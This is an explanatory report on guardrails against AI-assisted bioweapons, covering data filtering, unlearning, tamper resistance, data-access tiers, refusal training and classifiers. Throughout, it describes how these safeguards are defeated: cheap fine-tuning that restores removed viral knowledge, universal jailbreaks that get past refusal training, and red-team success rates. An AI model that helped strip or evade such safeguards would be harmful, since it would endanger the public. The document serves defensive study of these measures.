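# Guardrails against AI-assisted biological weapons: how they work, how they are tested and who should pay for them

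## What the guardrails are for and how they fit together

Guardrails, or safeguards, against AI-assisted biological weapons are technical and access measures that AI developers, DNA suppliers and governments use to stop AI systems from helping anyone carry out a biological attack. They are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Biological weapons are the main concern because some diseases spread from person to person. Anthrax does not spread readily this way. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. COVID-19, which does spread between people, has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, and the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years.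 Those two figures come from Steph Guerra, a biologist who leads work on AI and biology at the research institute RAND, in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the knowledge a vaccine laboratory uses can also help an attacker. A guardrail can therefore fail by letting a dangerous request through, or by wrongly flagging or blocking a harmless request or order, which is called a false positive.

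Researchers call AI's contribution uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the internet and other existing resources. Guerra describes a slightly wider set of dangers, in which AI could lower the technical, operational or motivational barriers that hold most people back, help someone get past the controls on materials, or yield designs that do not exist in nature. The size of these effects today is disputed. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans with a leading model. But an analysis of a 2025 laboratory study, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that language models often gave novices wrong advice.

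### What the model produces and where it runs

The guardrails anyone can put on a model depend largely on what goes into it, what comes out, and whose computers it runs on.

A general-purpose chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, learns mainly from text and answers in text. An agent is a chat model that can also operate software or equipment and work through a task in many steps. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 use a robotic laboratory, which ran six rounds of experiments on over 36,000 mixtures. According to the Hindustan Times, the cost of a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

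A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses that infect bacteria. The work may help lead to new treatments.

Users write to a chat model in ordinary language, which gives clues about the subject and often about the purpose. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can add a classifier, a separate model or component that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous and can block it. A design tool provides much less information for these methods to use, because its user enters a sequence or a set of desired properties without giving a reason. A vaccine researcher may enter much the same thing as someone with bad intentions. The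 developer can instead choose which data the tool learns from, or offer it under managed access, only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The developer can also filter inputs and outputs, which *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes among its seven priorities. However, such a filter has to judge what a molecule might do, which is harder than recognising a topic.

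Agents combine the two kinds of model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may have capabilities that testing either part alone does not reveal. It may also help defenders, because someone who wants a hosted agent to run a design tool has to make the request in words, which the agent's developer can check.

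A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can run classifiers, keep logs, suspend accounts and repair a weak guardrail soon after someone finds the weakness. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once it is released, the developer can't see requests, suspend accounts or recall the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the inability to recall a model as central to the policy problem. Developers have to build guardrails into an open-weight model before release, and those guardrails have to survive users who can alter the model. A RAND team found that removing them from several current models was easy and cheap. After release, the remaining guardrails are outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic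 DNA.

Even so, open-weight models support open research and let organisations run a model without depending on another company. Guerra cautions in an interview with RAND that hosted models are not tamper-proof either.

The same distinction applies to design tools. Pharmaceutical companies keep many of theirs private, so access is already narrow. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, an article from the news site Axios, reports that Guerra is more worried about openly available tools and data, including those from universities. She wants tiered access that still lets legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. It is unclear whether that can work without slowing research, because biologists have long shared their data freely and much of the field's progress depends on it.

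### From an intention to an attack

A would-be attacker who gets information from a model still has to obtain materials, produce a working weapon and release it. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, divides the pathway into two stages, planning and design followed by physical execution. Most of what a chat model can supply belongs to the first stage, but AI agents linked to automated laboratories have begun to do some of the work in the second.

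A guardrail can act at any stage, but a different group has to operate it at each one. The AI developer is best placed to notice someone gathering information, and the supplier is best placed to notice that person ordering materials. Production happens inside a laboratory, where few outsiders can see it. After a release, doctors and public-health agencies have to respond.

A guardrail at the information stage acts early but risks many false positives, because far more students than attackers ask questions about viruses. A suspicious order for materials is stronger evidence of an attack but leaves less time to respond. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-accelerated bioengineering, gives another reason to guard the materials stage. It argues that AI tools will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biological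 supply chain. If that is right, suppliers' checks remain useful even when a model's guardrails have failed.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* likewise spreads its priorities along the pathway. They begin with removing dangerous information from models and include bounties for people who report safety flaws, firmer enforcement of existing protections on materials and equipment, and better outbreak surveillance.

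### RAND's four lines of defence

In August, RAND (2026) published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which combines nine measures into one plan. The researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where each measure would make an attack harder. They considered only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, or about 70 million deaths based on the confirmed COVID-19 toll. An attack on the scale of the anthrax letters would be far below that threshold.

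| Line of defence | RAND's measures | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information | Three, including safeguards for open-weight models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Keep dangerous knowledge and tools from people with no legitimate need for them |
| Denying materials | One: wider screening of products and customers for biological precursors | Stop a plan from becoming a physical object |
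| Detecting misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Find an attacker before the attack |
| Responding and attributing | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Make an attack less attractive to plan |

Attribution means working out who was behind an attack. RAND counts both attribution and outbreak response as deterrents, which is why they appear in a strategy for prevention. An attacker who expects authorities to contain the outbreak quickly and trace it to its source has less to gain and more to lose.

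There are four lines because attackers differ. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes six attacker profiles drawn up by RAND's team, ranging from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose research nearly matches that of the United States. A refusal from a chat model or a DNA supplier might stop a lone person with little training. A state with its own laboratories may need neither the model nor the supplier, and is likely to be swayed only by the prospect of exposure and retaliation. Ideologically driven groups, by contrast, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

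Detection matters for attackers who can get around a barrier. Someone who uses several AI models and deals with several DNA suppliers and vendors may look harmless to each company, even if their overall pattern of activity is alarming. According to the key findings in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, seeing that pattern requires a central system for sharing information, which no company or agency can provide alone.

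RAND claimed in its announcement that the nine measures together "could meaningfully lower the risk", but it gave no figure. Several of them would be less effective if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that work should start before it is certain that AI can help with such weapons. Given how long the measures take to build, that is reasonable, even if, as she told Axios, AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Her argument does not settle which of the nine to fund first.

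### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that three guardrails stand in a row and each stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. (The numbers here are only for illustration.) Of 1,000 attempts, 200 get past the first guardrail, 40 past the second and 8 past the third:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Three fairly leaky barriers have then done as well as a single one that stops 99.2%.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If 100 of the 1,000 attempts have some feature that defeats all three layers, each layer could still stop 80% of attempts when tested alone. It would let through those 100 and another 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine. With all three layers in place, the 100 would all get through, along with about one of the other 900 (900 × 1/9 × 1/9 ×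 1/9 ≈ 1.2). The total would be 101 instead of 8, but tests of single layers would not reveal the difference. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts had the feature, about 17 would get through, roughly twice the original 8. At the extreme, the same 200 attempts defeat every layer, so 20% get through and the second and third layers stop nothing more.

Shared weaknesses of this kind are plausible here. A state with its own models and its own supply of materials escapes two lines of defence for the same reason, which is that it doesn't depend on outside suppliers. The layers can also fail together because a model without working guardrails might help its user get past the controls on materials. In October 2025 a study in *Science* reported that, in computer-based tests, DNA-screening software could miss some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The screening companies shipped fixes before the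 paper appeared. Developers generally put several technical safeguards on a model, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but three classifiers trained on the same examples probably share many blind spots. A classifier and a DNA supplier's check on its customers have less in common, so they come nearer to the 0.8%.

The 0.8% figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but one attacker may make many attempts. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Monitoring helps even when it doesn't block requests as they are made, because a developer who notices the series of attempts can stop it by closing the account.

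### Three kinds of spending

Discussions of money for "AI biosecurity" often run together three things that do different work.

Spending on AI guardrails covers building and running classifiers, managed access and monitoring, as well as research into models that resist tampering. Spending on testing covers finding out whether a model gives uplift and whether its guardrails hold. Testing includes red teaming, in which authorised experts try to defeat a guardrail so that its weaknesses can be repaired. Testing does not stop attackers by itself, so its value depends on someone acting on the results. General biodefence covers measures such as vaccines, treatments and outbreak detection, which a country would want even if AI did not exist, because pandemics also occur naturally.

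A call for investment from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, covers all three categories. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* lists the items: disease surveillance and diagnostics, medical countermeasures, forensics and attribution, model evaluation and safeguards, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The first three are general biodefence, and the fourth combines testing and guardrails. DNA screening doesn't fit neatly into any category, because suppliers have done it for more than two decades, since long before chat models, but it is also one of the few barriers left when someone uses an open-weight model. It makes most sense to count it with the guardrails and show its cost separately.

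RAND's nine measures are mixed in the same way. Three of them (early warning, attribution and outbreak response) are biodefence that would be useful against any epidemic. A government could spend heavily on those three and report the money as defence against AI-enabled weapons without changing the guardrails on AI models.

Sources disagree about which kind should come first. The War on the Rocks article treats the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses as the cornerstone of defence, with a few additions specific to AI, arguing that today's tools cannot invent a virus from nothing. RAND's strategy concentrates on preventing a release, and Guerra counts novel designs among the main dangers. The right priority depends largely on how soon AI can help produce something that existing vaccines and treatments do not cover. Until then, general biodefence can make up for some failures of the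 guardrails, though only after people have begun to fall ill.

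## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A chat model that refuses a dangerous request can often still answer it, because refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place. This is a particular weakness in open-weight models, whose guardrails are cheap to remove, according to RAND.

Some researchers therefore try to produce models that lack the knowledge altogether. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. Tamper-resistant training aims only to make guardrails hard to remove. Better methods are needed soon, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that open-weight models may continue to spread the dual-use capabilities of leading models within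 a few months of those models' release.

### How filtering works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers can filter dangerous material out of that collection before pretraining begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public account of this filtering. The study was a collaboration between EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

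To define what they wanted to remove, the researchers used a stand-in for dangerous material, taken from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its biology part combines public multiple-choice questions with 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves.

The researchers next used a language model to list key terms from those documents, and searched the whole training collection for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further review. Keyword searches take little computing power but are crude, since a paper on vaccines shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on weapons. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely each flagged document was to be hazardous. Documents that scored above a set threshold were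 to be dropped.

They tried two versions of the filter. The strict version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining collection. The more lenient version used the classifier in the final phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. It dropped 4.96% of the documents in that phase, while the strict version dropped 9.36%.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on the unfiltered collection for comparison. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

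Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much dangerous knowledge a model has. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though less than the best method applied after training did.

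Tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense showed no noticeable loss, which is a good result for a guardrail that adds under 1% to training compute. But these tests cover knowledge unrelated to the filtered material. Any damage is more likely to appear in ordinary biology, close to what the filter removes. The researchers also accept that removing so many documents may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

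### Whether the knowledge stays out

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It is the usual way to adapt a finished model to a new purpose, and also the main threat to any guardrail inside an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best guardrails added after training. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which a company might do for its own products, while the guardrails added after training did not hold up well.

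Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for a 10,000-step training run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this amount of training is not large in absolute terms, and suggest that good data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore hold back someone who lacks the data or the skill to retrain a model, but it offers little protection against a well-resourced group that has both.

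The other limit is that a filtered model can still use information it is given, even if nobody has altered the model. O'Brien and colleagues asked the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Many chat models can now search the web for such text. The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could find the same text without a model, which limits the uplift, but a novice might still need help to understand it.

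Nobody seems to have tested directly how useful a filtered model's help is when the model is given hazardous text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that models, like human experts, may be better at finding answers in fields they know. If so, a filtered model would make poorer use of hazardous text than an unfiltered one. The paper also lists, as an unsolved problem, tamper-resistant protection against models that retrieve such text. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, a method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, reduced the use of supplied passages. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

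A hosted model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage, because a developer could train the model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate library and connect the library only for trusted users.

### Filtering at AI companies, and newer methods

AI companies also filter their training data, but outsiders know little about how well they do it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that most leading laboratories use basic filtering for safety, and cites documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged success. A company's statement that it filters its data is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

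Published methods have improved since then. Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford (an independent researcher) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long article on farming contains two sentences about disease, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can hide only those two sentences.

Researchers testing data filtering removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. A model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about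 1/30 of the computing. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in ordinary biology and none in other sciences.

These experiments also addressed an older worry that a model may need to have learned about a danger to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Models with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would mean very many false positives in a commercial product.

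In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with extra pretraining steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on such text, their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model protected by filtering alone. The method also reduces some performance on the material the developer wants to keep, but this trade-off became more favourable as models grew.

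Maiwald and colleagues summarise another approach, which steers hazardous knowledge into a small part of the model during training. The developer can remove that part before release, or keep a complete copy for vetted users. This could suit a company that serves both the public and professional biologists.

Both medical studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons. The trend with size is still encouraging, because a guardrail that weakened as models grew would be of little use by the time the models became dangerous.

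Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. In some studies, removing toxic language from training data made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing knowledge than tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. If they are right, biology is one of the better subjects for filtering.

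### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning appeals to developers because it works on a model they already have. It needs only a short extra round of training, whereas pretraining a large model again can be extremely expensive. The developer gathers examples of the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. The extra training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted text while keeping it steady on the rest.

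Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark in 2024 along with a method of this kind, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU lowered models' scores on the hazardous questions while largely preserving their general abilities.

Such results did not last in later tests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning has consistently undone the existing methods within several hundred steps, and sometimes much sooner. Rathi and Radford compared RMU directly with their own filters. With their largest models, recovering the lost medical ability took about one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning data after RMU as after token removal, and RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

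A likely reason is that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers could still detect hazardous information inside models whose answers suggested that unlearning had succeeded. A low score on WMDP therefore cannot show that the knowledge is gone.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace hazardous knowledge with errors by adding documents full of false biology to the last phase of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

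*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* recommends developing unlearning further, but the evidence so far favours measures that act before or during pretraining. Unlearning may still be worth adding to a hosted model, because its users cannot retrain it freely.

### Making guardrails costly to remove

In tamper-resistant training, the developer assumes that someone will try to alter the model. During training, the developer simulates attempts to restore the unwanted behaviour and adjusts the parameters so that those attempts make less progress. An attacker with enough time and computing may still succeed. Developers hope that success will require so much of both that few people try, or that using a different model will be easier.

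Results have been modest. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it needed a lot of computing and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. *TamperBench* (2026) says that claims about other methods are hard to compare because studies use different attacks and measures, and it proposes a common set of tests.

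Weight locking, a newer method for genome models, makes ordinary fine-tuning less effective at restoring virus-related abilities and leaves the model's initial behaviour unchanged. Chan and colleagues, who helped develop it, report that attackers who understood the lock still recovered some of these abilities. They recommend it only as a supplement to other guardrails. Guerra told RAND that tamper-resistant guardrails would be ideal, but it was unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them.

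### Why missing data matters more for design tools

A developer who fails to keep dangerous knowledge out of a chat model can still train the model to refuse harmful requests. Biological design tools can hardly be trained this way, because they work on sequences and structures and have no representation of what their users intend. Chan and colleagues write that safety then depends on measures outside the model, namely the choice of training data and controls on access and outputs.

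Controls on access are often missing as well. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey covered 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. For such tools, the choice of training data may be the only guardrail a developer has applied.

The best-known case is Evo 2, a genome model trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. This worked at first. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that Evo 2 performed poorly on prediction tasks involving viruses that infect humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins with a similar result.

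Later work found weaknesses in the data exclusions for both Evo 2 and ESM3. In a 2025 study, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been excluded, and its predictions about human viruses improved, though its ability on one of the more worrying tasks was only modest. Red teaming of ESM3 also recovered some of what the exclusion was supposed to prevent. Neither Black's study nor the red teaming compared the model with an otherwise identical version trained on unfiltered data, so it was hard to tell how much protection the exclusions had given.

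Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein collections with and without viral data, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Their models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the collection, and the narrowest removed 0.11%. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter had about 1.6 times the effect of the narrowest, and neither noticeably worsened predictions about other proteins.

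Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting what a mutation does to a viral protein, but 99% as much for other proteins. A developer could therefore build a larger and more useful tool without passing on most of the gain to virus work.

Fine-tuning the models on the missing data removed the protection by restoring almost all of their lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though that is an extrapolation. Suitable data were also easy to find because most viral sequences are already public.

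The size of the effect is also uncertain. The average drop in scores on viral proteins came mostly from one family of viruses, so the exclusion gave much less protection for some others. The researchers trained each model only once and tested a single design. They measured how well the models predict protein properties, and there is no accepted way to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

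If anyone with the right data can add the missing knowledge to a model, it makes sense to control the data as well. More than 100 researchers endorsed that principle after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took up the idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), and a longer paper by an overlapping group sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the systems are unrelated.

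| Level | Data it covers | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All data not named in the other levels, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Data that teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on the rate of downloads |
| 2 | Data on certain properties of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect | Accredited identity, with stronger checks on unusual activity |
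| 3 | Data on properties such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with properties more dangerous than those found in nature | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

At the upper levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a trusted research environment, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. But training a large model takes far more computing than most health research, and a model trained on the most hazardous data might itself have to stay inside the environment.

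Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data, which makes the proposal more practical because nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied. The levels would therefore not have prevented the cheap retraining in the ESM-2 experiments, which relied on public data. They would matter most for data from future experiments that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such data especially useful for training dangerous models, and producing the data takes money and expertise.

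The main objection is that restriction slows science, and past experience gives biologists reason to worry. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to individual human genetic data through committees. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the committees can take months to decide, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Such delays would hurt a small laboratory more than a large company with its own data.

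They reply that the rules can be narrow and fast. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) likewise reports that they want most biological data to stay open. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write objective rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to a neutral body. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with public grants, and public money would help build the secure computing that small laboratories could not afford. Restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The proposers add that controlling the most sensitive data could make it safer to release models openly, which would benefit science.

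In principle, this answers the objection fairly well. Deadlines and appeals address the specific faults of the existing committees, but only if the board has enough expert staff to handle them. The outbreak exemption is harder to get right. Researchers need data most urgently when a dangerous virus is spreading, which is also when the data may be most sensitive, and anything released then will remain public after the outbreak ends. Other countries with major biology laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, or the data would be published there instead.

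The levels also assume that a model needs data about a particular kind of virus to become good at working with it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their categories as hypotheses, and say they would have to revise them if models could learn the same things from large amounts of more ordinary sequence data. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. The ESM-2 experiments give the assumption some support, since removing one group of viruses had little effect on a model's performance with others. Maiwald and Crook worked on both that study and the proposal, so a test by an unconnected group, on a different kind of model, would be useful before any government writes the levels into law.

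## Refusing and blocking dangerous requests

Even a carefully filtered chat model keeps much of the biology that doctors and students need, and some of it could also help an attacker. Refusal training is meant to stop the model from giving that help, as are classifiers on hosted models.

### What refusal training does

Refusal training comes after pretraining, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several ways of doing it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour and train the model to imitate them. Some examples show a refusal to help with a weapon, and others show helpful answers to harmless questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and the training rewards the model for giving the kind of answer they prefer. Another AI system can make the comparisons instead, following written principles,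 so developers can produce far more comparisons. Adversarial training adds examples written to trick the model, so that it learns to resist them.

All of these methods use examples to teach a model to refuse, so it may not refuse a request that looks unlike those examples. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a broad set of harmful requests. Developers worry most about this kind because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them.

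Refusal training does little against people who use jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They assembled jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons and kept only those that worked on a model without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refusal training but no classifiers, blocked 14% of them.

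They also compared models on a sample of prompts from a red-teaming programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and about 14% of the time against one with it. Both figures are low, probably because many red teamers had changed the meaning of the questions, but the small gap between them suggests that refusal training did little to stop these attacks. It still stops many people who directly ask for something dangerous, but a developer who expects determined attackers needs another guardrail.

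### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, began with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons allowed content such as high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and blocked content including help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the list of allowed content essential for keeping false positives down. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and retrain the classifier.

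A few pages of rules are not enough to train a classifier, so the researchers used them to produce synthetic examples. A language model without refusal training wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these to get more examples, and had a model write new jailbreak attempts based on known ones. They also added a large pool of harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations. Classifiers improved with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger underlying models.

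With synthetic examples, a developer doesn't have to wait for real attackers to supply the data. But the classifier then learns from imagined conversations, which may differ from what customers write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's later system, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

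### Screening a conversation as it happens

The first system had an input classifier, which checked the user's message, and an output classifier, which checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system stopped the answer. Checking only finished answers would be simpler, but users would have to wait for the whole text before seeing any of it.

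The training examples had labels only for whole answers, so the classifier had to learn to predict how an answer would turn out from its beginning. Sharma and colleagues first trained it to match the answer's label at every token, then gradually shifted to judging it on its highest estimate so far. This is closer to how the system works in use, where one high estimate is enough to stop an answer.

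Classifiers that check questions and answers separately can miss an exchange that is harmful only when the two are put together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the question. In red teaming, it cut the rate of serious weaknesses by more than half, but it needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

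They recovered that cost, and much more, by using signals from inside the model. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

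The researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not flag a whole conversation. They also gave most weight to the parts of each example that the probe rated most harmful, so that it was not penalised for rating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. On about 7,000 exchanges recorded during red teaming, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. This was almost as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

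In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the separate classifier. The system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Because escalation leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the developer can set the probe to be quite sensitive. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

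The probe and the separate classifier also make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute.

### How well Anthropic's classifiers perform

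The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for ordinary use. An improved version, with rules on chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone on the same attempts. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 0.38-point figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That rate is more relevant to biosecurity.

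Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100% | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 red-teaming attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
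| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier that escalates to a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
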